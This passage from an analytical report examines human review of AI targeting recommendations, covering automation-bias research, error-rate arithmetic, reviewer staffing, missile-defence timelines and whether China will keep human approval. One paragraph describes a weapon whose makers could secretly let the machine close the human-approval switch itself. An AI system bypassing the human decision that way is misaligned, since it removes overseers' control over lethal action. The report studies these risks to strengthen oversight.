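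The cadets were also more sceptical of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the civilians leaned clearly towards agreeing. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference between the groups but say they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with (77% correct in practice, against 52% for the civilians), though the difference remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores. The cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and a military academy may simply attract people who stick to their first answer.

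Both groups made their own judgment before seeing the AI's, an advantage that many real operators lack. They also received wrong advice about half the time. Real targeting software should be wrong much less often, and the research on rare errors suggests that people would then catch a smaller share of them. The test also covered only errors of commission, so it didn't measure how often people miss something because the AI failed to flag it.

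### Did people reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to distrust good advice than to accept bad advice. The published numbers don't support rates this high.

Participants counted as rejecting advice if they kept their first answer. The paper describes an analysis limited to rounds where the advice contradicted that answer, but the analysis seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet. With 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of every nine, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice. Advice that is right half the time should contradict the first answer in only about half of those, yet the analysis contains 516 rounds. If it does include rounds where the AI agreed, a cadet who was right, saw the AI confirm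 it and changed nothing counts as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The crew of the USS Vincennes seem to have misread the computer's data rather than distrusted it, although the case has also been cited as an example of algorithm aversion. More trust in the computer wouldn't have helped someone who thought it showed a descending fighter.

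Studies of experts provide better evidence that people overrule good advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's scores for teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the scores. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. Noticing an error also had little effect on whether they revised a rating, since they revised 21% of ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

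Doctors have a similar problem. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed patients better with a language model's help than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But doctors using the AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. If that result is right, the harm from overruling correct diagnoses roughly cancelled out the benefit of the doctors' corrections.

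Reliance on a tool can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

### When a human check reduces errors

Simple arithmetic shows how much a reviewer has to catch to be useful. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 50 of them wrong, so its error rate, *p*, is 5%. A person reviews them all, catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, and wrongly overrules a share *w* of the correct ones. The errors that remain are those the person missed plus those the person added:

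team error = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)w

If software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who catches 80% of them and wrongly overrules 2% of the correct recommendations leaves 10 mistakes and adds 19. The team's error rate is then 2.9%, below the software's 5%. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the mistakes, 35 remain alongside the 19 new ones, and the team's error rate is 5.4%, higher than the software's alone.

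The check reduces errors when the team's error rate is lower than *p*:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)w < p

Subtracting *p* from both sides and rearranging gives:

pd > (1 − p)w

In other words, the reviewer has to remove more mistakes than they add. This gets harder as the software improves, because there are fewer mistakes to remove and more correct recommendations to spoil. A reviewer who wrongly overrules 2% of correct recommendations would need to catch at least this many of the mistakes:

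| Software's error rate | Share of mistakes the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | Impossible, even if the reviewer catches them all |

The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of correct ratings. If people with those rates could overrule an AI, they would reduce its errors only if it was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. Rating videos is very different from checking targets, though, and a person who has to approve a killing may be more careful.

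The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. When software recommends strikes, a missed mistake may kill civilians, while a wrongly refused strike may let a launcher escape. The reviewer who catches only 30% of mistakes prevents 15 wrongful strikes but also blocks 19 lawful ones. That is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a missed opportunity, and most people would surely say it is. In missile defence, the same reviewer could do more harm than good, because refusing a correct recommendation may mean losing a ship.

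The values of *d* and *w* can also vary for the same person. A tired reviewer catches fewer mistakes, and any reviewer will catch some kinds more often than others. As the *EduPanel* experts showed, large errors are easier to spot, and a reviewer may miss every error that comes from a record they also rely on. A single flaw can also cause many mistakes. Feldstein warned that, because machines now do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, design flaws can easily cause "outsized problems". A reviewer who can't recognise the effects of one flaw may approve hundreds of bad targets.

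The formula also excludes cases the software doesn't flag, unless we count "nothing to report" as a recommendation. If we do, *d* is probably much lower for these cases, since people rarely check everything the software didn't flag.

A check that fails this arithmetic may still be necessary for other reasons, such as legal responsibility. But anyone who defends human approval because it prevents mistakes needs at least a rough estimate of *p*, *d* and *w*.

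### Showing the evidence and the uncertainty

Showing reviewers why the software made its recommendation doesn't reliably help them catch its errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the harm. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that explanations can increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch.

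That condition is a good guide to designing a targeting display. A paragraph explaining that a building's size, fences and position suggest a naval facility adds to the reviewer's reading without giving them anything to check. A recent photograph beside the old one, with both dates visible, would let the reviewer see the change in seconds. This distinction matters more with language models because, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes, their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. In the Chinese ship case, a familiar report format seems to have had a similar effect.

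People who pay attention to confidence scores will benefit from accurate ones but will be harmed more than others by misleading ones. West Point cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers said the adviser had been thoroughly tested and 4.6% when they said it was still in testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond sensibly to evidence of reliability. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong suggestions at random to both kinds of adviser, so the label the cadets relied on gave no real information about which suggestion to trust.

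A score of 0.94 should therefore mean that about 94 of every 100 recommendations with that score are right. Developers can test this on past cases. They also need to test it under the conditions of the current war, because a score that was accurate for tanks in a desert may be far too high for lorries in a city.

Operators of space sensors have asked for some of the same information. MACHINA is software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for the US Space Force. An operator gives it a goal, such as tracking a particular satellite, and the software breaks this into requests for individual telescopes and schedules them. For *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (2024), Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues interviewed seven or eight of MACHINA's developers and likely users (the paper gives both numbers) and drew up 22 requirements.

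The users wanted to see which goals had produced a schedule and to preview how it would run. They also wanted each object's history, including its past manoeuvres and when a telescope had last observed it. One pointed out that the existing system "would be fooled if two objects changed places" while no sensor was tracking them. The users wanted to set priorities themselves, since they might know about a political event or a change in the commander's plans that was not reflected in the software. One said a person should give final approval before the telescopes carried out a schedule.

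These are sensible requests from people who know the work, but the interviews can't show whether meeting them would help anyone catch a bad schedule. Fitzgerald and colleagues studied trust, and more trust isn't always better. A preview that helps an operator notice a missing satellite raises *d*, while an attractive timeline that only reassures them may lower it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) has the same limit. It surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Their answers can reveal which systems officers would accept, but not how many mistakes they would notice.

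### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A more promising remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the software's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It helps because someone who has already called a building a school has to explain the disagreement if the software calls it a naval facility, while someone who sees the software's answer first may find signs of a navy in the same photograph.

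Before a planned strike, an analyst could look at recent images of the building without its label and write down what it seems to be, and only then see the target record. If the description and the record differed, the target would go back for more work. The check is independent only if the images are newer than the record or come from another source, because an analyst who looked at the imagery that produced the original error might well repeat it.

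The evidence doesn't suggest that judging first will remove automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn's participants answered first, and many still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In Everett's trial, doctors benefited from the AI whether its opinion came first or second. Judging first also takes time, and annoyed users may start entering a quick guess to get to the recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work.

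Software designers can use that result. In many systems, approving a recommendation takes one click, while refusing it requires a written reason. Making both equally easy should encourage people to refuse more bad recommendations, although they would probably refuse more good ones too.

### Adding a second approver

If one person misses half of the software's mistakes, a second person who works independently should catch half of what is left. But the second person will also make mistakes of their own. Suppose the software is wrong 5% of the time, each approver catches half of its mistakes and wrongly refuses 2% of good recommendations, and either of them can stop a strike:

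| Per 1,000 recommendations | Wrongful strikes approved | Good strikes refused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One approver | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| Two approvers | 12.5 | 37.6 | 50.1 |

The second approver halves the number of wrongful strikes but slightly increases the total number of errors. A second approver is worth having if a wrongful strike is more than about one and a half times as bad as a missed good one. The case for one is therefore strong when civilians may be nearby, and weaker when software is scheduling telescopes.

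To keep the two judgments independent, the second approver should see the evidence before learning what the first decided, and ideally have a different source to consult.

A second check would take fewer staff than one might expect. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If a second officer spent ten minutes on each target, the checks would take about 2,170 hours in all, or 57 hours a day, which is about seven people working eight-hour shifts. The 1,000 targets of the first day would have needed about 21 people, who could have started days earlier on any targets chosen in advance. Only some of Maven's more than 100,000 users are qualified to review a target, but a shortage of people isn't a convincing reason to skip a second check on buildings, which can't move.

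### Planted errors, records and practice

If people miss rare mistakes, one solution is to add test mistakes so that people see them more often. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. When a screener reports the weapon, the machine shows that it was a test. The tests keep screeners looking and measure how many of the fake weapons they catch.

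A targeting team could do the same in exercises by mixing known errors into the software's recommendations. If the team catches 40 out of 50, its *d* is about 80%, though with only 50 tests the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about two thirds to nine tenths. The errors should resemble real ones, such as an out-of-date record or a relative carrying a militant's phone, because people who practise on obvious mistakes may learn to catch only those. Planting false targets in live operations would be far more dangerous, because the team might miss one and attack it.

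*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training staff with cases known to be wrong, and adds that overriding the software shouldn't harm anyone's career when managers judge staff by how much they process. The second point deserves as much attention as the first, because an officer who has learned to spot bad targets may still approve them if each refusal makes the unit look slow.

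The effect of general education about AI is less clear. In the cadet study, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice once the researchers controlled for West Point attendance. Practice scores made no clear difference either. Something about the cadets helped them, but the study can't identify what a training course would need to copy.

Records help with mistakes that nobody catches in time. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that simply copies existing military tasks can make the same error faster.

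Checking approved strikes afterwards for errors requires a large sample. If reviewers examine 200 approved strikes and find no wrongful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, or 195 wrongful strikes across 13,000 targets. Reviewers would also have to examine refused recommendations to learn how many good ones people had turned down.

Finally, people need practice at doing the job without the software. RAND worries that analysts will lose their skills, and an analyst who can no longer identify a launcher unaided can't tell when the software has misidentified one. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling that they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. Horowitz and Kahn's participants who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared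 with over 25% for those who got every one wrong. This is consistent with skill protecting people from bad advice, but the researchers measured participants' existing skill rather than training them. Regular exercises with the software switched off would show whether a unit can still do the job unaided.

### Five procedures for an Australian unit

The Cove's article about the commander with 90 seconds to approve an ally's AI recommendation also proposes five procedures. They are examples for units to adapt and try in exercises, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work.

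| Procedure | What people would do |
|---|---|
| Call-and-response | The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about its data. The commander acknowledges each one before authorising. |
| Bias flag | Staff mark a recommendation if the training data is of unknown origin or came from an ally, or if someone has recently updated the model. |
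| Second pair of eyes | A second person with authority must approve strikes above a set threshold, such as a high chance of civilian harm. |
| Legal officer's script | The legal officer asks five set questions, and the commander acknowledges them. |
| After-action review | The unit records the model, its confidence, the checks and any flags, and sends the record up for wider review. |

The legal officer's first question, whether the unit can tell that the target is lawful from evidence "independent of the AI", is probably the most valuable part of the proposal. A commander who has to answer "no" knows that the strike depends entirely on the software. The last question, what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds, may bring out a doubt that nobody has mentioned. But in the article's example the legal officer has only 30 seconds, or six seconds for each question, so a unit would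 have to find most of the answers before the recommendation reached the commander.

The call-and-response makes sure that the commander has heard the important facts, much as pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers, but it can't reveal that one of those facts is wrong. Repeating "zero point nine four" aloud might even make the commander more likely to believe the number.

The bias flag changes the paperwork and makes a later review more likely, but it doesn't stop a strike, so it would mainly benefit future targets. It might also appear so often that people soon learn to ignore it. An Australian unit using American software, for example, would have to flag nearly every recommendation as coming from an ally.

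Whether the second-pair-of-eyes rule catches errors depends on the threshold the unit sets and the information that triggers a second review. If a strike needs a second approver only when the estimate of civilian harm is high, an outdated record can defeat the rule. For example, if the database still lists a school as a naval building, the estimate may be low and the strike may never reach the second approver. Also reviewing a random sample of targets rated low-risk would give the unit some chance of finding such cases.

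### Changes to Maven after Minab

Palantir's upgrades to Maven are meant to make it review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, which is a reasonable response to the Minab school strike. How much they help depends on what the system examines in that second review, and Keating's summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg report doesn't include that detail.

If Maven only rereads the same database, it will find the same naval facility again. A useful review would compare the record with another source, such as new satellite images, public websites or the separate tool in which an analyst had noted the change in 2019. Even a simple check on the age of the imagery could send an old record back to a person.

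Before the strike, staff had reportedly counted on Maven to flag outdated information. The upgrade gives them more reason to stop checking for themselves. In a hypothetical example, the new review cuts the software's error rate from 5% to 2%, but its users relax and catch 40% of the remaining mistakes instead of 80%. If they still wrongly overrule 2% of good recommendations, the team's error rate rises from 2.9% to about 3.2%, and the wrongful strikes that get through rise from 10 to 12 per 1,000 recommendations. Research on highly accurate aids gives some reason to worry about this effect.

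Users would be more likely to stay alert if Maven showed them what it had reviewed. Marking a target "checked" encourages the approver to trust it, but a note such as "latest image: seven years old; no other source found" would show what still needs to be done. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

The Pentagon could test whether the changes work by running the old and new versions of Maven on target records that analysts already know are out of date. It would need to count how many records each version flags, and then how many of the unflagged ones its users catch.

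## When is there too little time for a person to decide?

Most ways of making human approval more reliable, such as adding a second reviewer, take extra time. Frank Kendall, US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, thinks future battles won't leave enough time even for one reviewer. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he told a defence forum in December 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He accepted human supervision of the AI but expected people to lose if they tried to intervene.

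The argument covers two situations. In one, an attack arrives before a person can respond. If a ship's crew must approve every shot, the ship cannot defend itself against such an attack, and the sailors die before anyone has exercised any judgment. In the other, a person could respond in time, but a rival's machine decides sooner. Suppose two armed drones spot each other at the same moment and each needs two seconds to aim. If one side also waits three seconds for a person's approval, it loses every time, however good that person's judgment is. Losing may not protect civilians either, because the winner may care less about them.

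Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gives an example of the first situation in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. A Chinese hypersonic missile is on its way and the United States has 90 seconds to respond. Michael said a human operator might not be able to make out the target, while an automatic response in space would carry little risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon had posed a similar hypothetical to Anthropic, asking whether the Pentagon could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile. Software can help without deciding to fire, though, by calculating an intercept and leaving the launch to an officer.

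Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, also says that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). It ranks the dangers of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. But the strategy is about adopting AI quickly, for instance by giving troops new models within 30 days of their public release, and it doesn't tell commanders to stop approving strikes.

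### Where the seconds go

Whether a person has time to decide depends on how long everything else takes:

time left to decide = time available − (detect + identify + act + take effect)

Here "act" means aiming and launching, and "take effect" means the time the bullets or interceptor need to reach the target.

In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun, its last line of defense, shot it down. US destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. Tollast (2024) writes in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* that such missiles fly at around 1,100 km/h. At that speed, a missile eight miles away would reach the ship in 42 seconds, and one a mile away in just over five.

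In the hypothetical case in the first column below, the gun detects a missile at two miles and has to destroy it by half a mile, which leaves about eight seconds. The second column uses Michael's 90 seconds. The split between steps in those two columns is invented, but it shows how the steps use up the available time.

| Step | Close-in ship defence | Ballistic or hypersonic missile defence | Planned strike on a building |
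|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 8 seconds | 90 seconds | Weeks or more |
| Detect | 1 second | 10 seconds | Months or years earlier |
| Identify | 2 seconds | 15 seconds | Months or years earlier, then a recheck |
| Act | 1 second | 5 seconds | Hours |
| Take effect | 3 seconds | 45 seconds | Minutes to hours |
| **Left to decide** | **1 second** | **15 seconds** | **Days** |

In close-in defence, the human operator is the bottleneck, because nobody can understand a warning, consider whether it might be wrong and press a button in one second.

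Fifteen seconds is little time, but it can be enough for a trained crew facing one missile. When the destroyer USS Carney faced anti-ship ballistic missiles in the Red Sea, its commander, Jeremy Robertson, said that dealing with one took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. In that time the crew had to establish that the missile was coming towards them and within range, and make sure nobody was out on deck (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). The comparison is rough because these were not the missiles in Michael's example and Robertson wouldn't say which weapons the ship used.

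Deciding in time is much harder when several missiles arrive at once. If an officer has 15 seconds and needs five for each missile, there is time for three. Ten would take 50 seconds, so the last approval would come 35 seconds too late. The officer could approve the whole group at once, but would then be judging the attack as a whole and not each object in it.

Better sensors can help too. Spotting the missile 20 seconds earlier would leave 35 seconds to decide instead of 15. In the drone duel, the side that waits for approval can still win if it sees its opponent more than three seconds sooner.

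Waiting for approval rarely delays a planned strike. The president gave the final order for the Iran campaign on the afternoon of 27 February 2026, at least seven hours before the attack began at 1:15 the next morning, Washington time. According to the Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US forces had spent 30 days moving into position and that planning had taken months, and in some cases years. A half-hour check of a building during those months would not have delayed the attack.

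A mobile launcher falls between these cases. If it will drive away in ten minutes, a careful check may let it escape. That can be a serious loss if the launcher is about to fire, but the attackers usually won't die if they don't decide instantly.

### Deciding before the missile arrives

Navies have dealt with the one-second problem for decades through pre-delegation, in which people decide in advance. Phalanx, the gun that saved the Gravely, first went to sea in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search for a threat, evaluate it, track it, fire and check whether it hit by itself. Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the purpose of such guns as "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

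According to *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a naval training text, the crew can run the Phalanx gun in automatic or manual mode. A person therefore decides whether automatic mode suits the ship's surroundings, including whether any friendly aircraft might come close. A wrong decision can waste ammunition even if nobody gets hurt. Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and holds 1,550, so it can fire for about 21 seconds before someone has to reload it.

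Aegis, the combat system aboard the Vincennes, lets people decide more beforehand. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Operators control Aegis with "doctrine statements", which specify an action for the system to take automatically when a target meets certain conditions. Under a hypothetical statement, the ship would fire at anything within ten miles that is less than 50 metres above the sea, heading for the ship at over 800 km/h and not identifying itself as friendly. An airliner cruising at ten kilometres would not meet the height condition.

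The captain also sets limits on people. A US Navy training presentation, FAS's *Battle Orders*, tells captains to state in their written orders how much freedom the tactical action officer, who runs the fight on the captain's behalf, has to release weapons. The same orders can contain engagement criteria and pre-planned responses. A captain can spend days thinking about these orders and ask colleagues to check them for mistakes, which is impossible once a missile is eight seconds away.

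US policy has long treated this kind of defence as a special case. In 2012 the Department of Defense allowed supervised autonomous weapons to protect crewed ships and bases from "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, but barred them from selecting humans as targets. According to DefenseScoop (2023), the 2023 version of the policy exempts similar defences from senior-level review if they target equipment, and extends the exemption to weapons that protect deployed drones and robotic vehicles. That extension is harder to justify than the original rule, because losing a drone doesn't kill a crew.

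Many people who oppose autonomous weapons accept missile defence because most of their objections don't apply to it. An incoming missile has no crew and can't surrender. The people who would die if it got through are aboard the ship under attack, a ship's gun such as Phalanx reaches only a few miles, and shooting down a missile is unlikely to widen the war. But these reasons apply only if the target is a missile. Phalanx can also fire at helicopters and small boats, which usually have people in them, and in 2003 the crew of a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, believing it was a missile.

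Kendall makes a similar point in a book excerpt, *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026). He argues that "defensive" can't be the dividing line because an autonomous air-defence system can attack an airliner. A more useful test would be what else could meet the conditions that make the weapon fire. Very little besides a missile skims the waves towards a warship at high speed, but an unidentified aircraft near a busy airport could be an airliner carrying hundreds of passengers.

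Michael dislikes deciding such cases one at a time. He says that Anthropic offered the Pentagon an exception for the hypersonic missile and another for drone swarms, and that he replied that exceptions don't work because he can't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks. A military can reasonably object to needing a supplier's permission for each new use. But the military's own rules have relied on exceptions since 2012, and they should, because the argument for firing automatically at a missile doesn't apply to a weapon that targets people.

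Pre-delegation also moves much of the human judgment into testing. Kendall suggests making a named official responsible for verifying that an autonomous weapon follows the law, much as officials certify that aircraft are safe to fly. In 2026 he said that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, commanders should let it decide, but added, "you got to be confident of that", according to Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’*. Hegseth, by contrast, tells staff in his strategy to eliminate "blockers" in testing and certification. Some of those may be pointless paperwork, but if a navy skips a test of an automatic gun, nobody can run that test during an attack.

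### A thousand targets in a day

People could have had time to review each target even though US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Spending 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 person-hours, or about 42 reviewers each working a 12-hour shift. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 1,000 in about 5.6 hours.

Both review times are assumptions. The 20 seconds comes from the disputed account of Lavender in Gaza, and nobody has published a comparable figure for Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House worries that approval could become "a mere formality". That may have happened, but the number of strikes doesn't prove it, because 42 reviewers is not many for a large military. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the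 American targeting cell for fleeting targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had more than 2,000 staff.

Many of the reviews also didn't have to happen that day. Caine said the opening salvos hit "hundreds of preplanned targets". Suppose 800 of the 1,000 were already on the list when US forces began moving into position 30 days earlier. Reviewing those would have taken 400 hours, or about 13 hours a day, which two people could have managed. The other 200 would have needed nine reviewers on the day.

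Later strike rates fit the idea of a long prepared list. The four-day total was only about 2,000, so the rate must have fallen to roughly 330 a day after the first day. It later settled between 300 and 500, according to figures from the research institute CSIS in Al-Monitor (2026). Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found the same pattern in Israel's 2024 campaign in Lebanon, with 1,600 targets on the first day and 280 on a day later that week. But the fall could have other causes, such as tired aircrews or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

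There is also evidence that the military could handle new targets at this pace. General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said it had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", Lyngaas reported. The military usually calls targets "dynamic" when staff didn't schedule them in advance. Kurilla was describing the system's capacity, so his figure doesn't show how many of the first day's targets were new, and the Pentagon hasn't published that number.

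Preparing early also carries a risk, because the facts can change, as they had at Minab. Rechecking all 1,000 targets against newer evidence, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours of work. About four people could do this in the last 48 hours by working 12-hour shifts on both days.

At the later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, spending half an hour on each would take 13 to 21 reviewers, which commanders can provide if they plan for it. If they assign only three, each target gets between four and seven minutes, and the shortage of time is due to their staffing decision rather than the enemy.

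### Spending the time that AI saves

AI can also give people more time to think. General David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, spoke at the same 2023 forum as Kendall but described a different aim, to let analysts "do what only humans can do", including making the decision. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said in 2026 that analysts once spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

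Suppose an analyst used to spend ten hours on a target. By Cukor's estimate, only 18 minutes of that went on analysis. If software cuts the time spent gathering information to 12 minutes, the analyst can still spend 18 minutes on analysis and get through 20 targets in the same ten hours. Or the analyst can give the commander ten targets, still ten times as many as before, and spend 48 minutes analyzing each, more than twice as long as before.

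The US military appears, from public figures, to have used much of the saving to strike more targets with fewer staff. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using the software performed as well as the 2003 cell of 2,000. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift to handle 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get just over 14 minutes of one person's time, for the review and all other work.

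CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or judgment. That is plausible, but its evidence is about output, and a targeting cell can match another's speed while making more mistakes. Finding more targets also creates more work for people. Kurilla says Central Command needed more humans to review and approve potential targets as the data grew. A military that buys faster software without adding reviewers has therefore chosen to give each target less attention.

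### Will China drop human approval?

The argument from speed often relies on a prediction about rivals. Kendall expects some states to adopt lethal autonomy regardless of ethical concerns. Ross Coffman, a retired general, says China and others aim to replace the human. He gave Task & Purpose the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically.

The best public evidence on China's plans is in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published for companies in 2023 and 2024, and read a large share of them. The military wanted software to predict unrest from news and social media, find submarines by sound, and combine satellite images with other data. Most of the requests about targeting were for finding, fixing and tracking targets, and a few were for damage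 assessment. American advocates of human control want to automate these same steps.

One request, for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, comes closer to Kendall's prediction. One operator could hardly approve each shot by 80 armed drones in a fast fight. But the aircraft might be used for reconnaissance, and a system that controls where they fly would not necessarily choose their targets.

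The study shows that China wants to make decisions faster, but it isn't good evidence of whether China plans to keep people involved in them. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents, found no requests for major weapons, and left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, so plans for autonomous weapons could easily be missing. They also can't tell which of the requested systems worked or entered service.

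They do report that Chinese leaders see AI as a way to compensate for weaknesses in their officer corps. Leaders who distrust their officers might prefer a machine's judgment, or they might use better communications to make more of the decisions themselves.

China's official statements don't settle whether a person must make the decision. One that Probasco and colleagues quote calls for AI as "a strong support to command and decision-making", which implies that a person is still in command. In a 2021 position paper, China said that people should keep control of relevant weapon systems, and in 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. However, when China described the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable in 2022, one of the characteristics it listed was that they can't be stopped once started. By that description, a weapon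 that can be stopped might be acceptable even if no one approved its targets.

Other countries could not easily check a Chinese promise to leave the final decision to a person. Kendall points out that a weapon can automate everything except that decision, which a person makes with a switch, and that its makers can secretly include a way for the machine to close the switch itself. China can't check American promises either. Kendall has heard representatives of several democracies say they will pursue the technology because they fear less principled countries will. If every government acts on that fear, they may all automate even though each would have preferred that nobody did.

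It is therefore prudent to prepare for a rival that drops human approval, without copying it everywhere. The rival would gain an advantage in close-in defence and drone duels, but very little in planned strikes, where approval causes no delay. Its machines could also become a weakness. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that opponents can corrupt an autonomous system's data or manipulate what it senses. A force that fires without checking may waste its missiles on decoys.

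The same group says that on-the-loop supervision becomes rubber-stamping when decisions must be very fast. If so, the useful human decisions are the earlier ones, such as where to switch the machine on and what it may fire at.

### When both sides automate

Speed can help each side win a fight and still leave both worse off, because leaders may lose the chance to stop it. Suppose two rivals each program their drones and ships to answer any attack in 30 seconds. A drone fires by mistake, and the two governments need ten minutes to find out what happened and speak to each other. By then there have been 20 replies. If each is 20% larger than the last, as in the earlier example, the twentieth is about 38 times the size of the original attack. If a person had taken five minutes to approve each reply, there would have been only two by then, and the second would have been 1.44 times the size of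 the original attack.

Real fighting would be messier, since missiles take time to reach their targets and forces run out of them. The danger is greatest for weapons already close to each other, and for jamming and cyberattacks, which can take effect almost at once. Two highly automated forces have never fought a war, so how serious the danger is remains untested.

Financial markets offer a partial comparison. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. A five-second pause in trading of one important contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped stop the fall. Two countries at war have no exchange that can pause them both, so they would have to agree on a pause beforehand or build delays into their own systems.

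Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on decision-support systems could lead China to miscalculate and escalate a conflict, even without autonomous weapons. Suppose the United States pulls a ship back to show restraint, but Chinese software analyzing shipping data and news reports classifies the move as preparation for an attack. A commander who trusts the software may strike first. The United States would have trouble preventing this if it didn't know how the software would classify its signals. Probasco and colleagues recommend talks on responsible use, though they doubt the two countries will reach a binding agreement. Their warning is a judgment about how such systems might be used, and the procurement documents can't show how likely such a miscalculation is.

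Governments can reduce the risk by limiting what they pre-delegate. A ship can shoot down an incoming missile automatically while its captain, or someone more senior, decides whether to attack the launch site. A mobile launcher may escape during the delay and fire again. But the ship has survived the first missile, so its commanders have some time to find out who fired it and whether they meant to.

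## What is different about decisions in space?

People who want faster military decisions usually argue that a human would be too slow. Some writers on space warfare go further, arguing that distance makes a human decision physically impossible. Whether they are right depends on the decision, because pointing a telescope at a satellite is very different from destroying one.

### Six kinds of decision

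| Decision | Time available | Cost of a mistake | Who or what decides today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Usually hours to days | Wasted fuel, or a collision | Software on Starlink satellites; staff at many other operators |
| Sensor tasking | Minutes to hours | A satellite goes unwatched for a while | Mostly software, using priorities that people set |
| Response to jamming | Seconds to adapt; longer to act against the jammer | Lost service, or an attack on the wrong party | Equipment often adapts by itself; commanders decide whether to attack |
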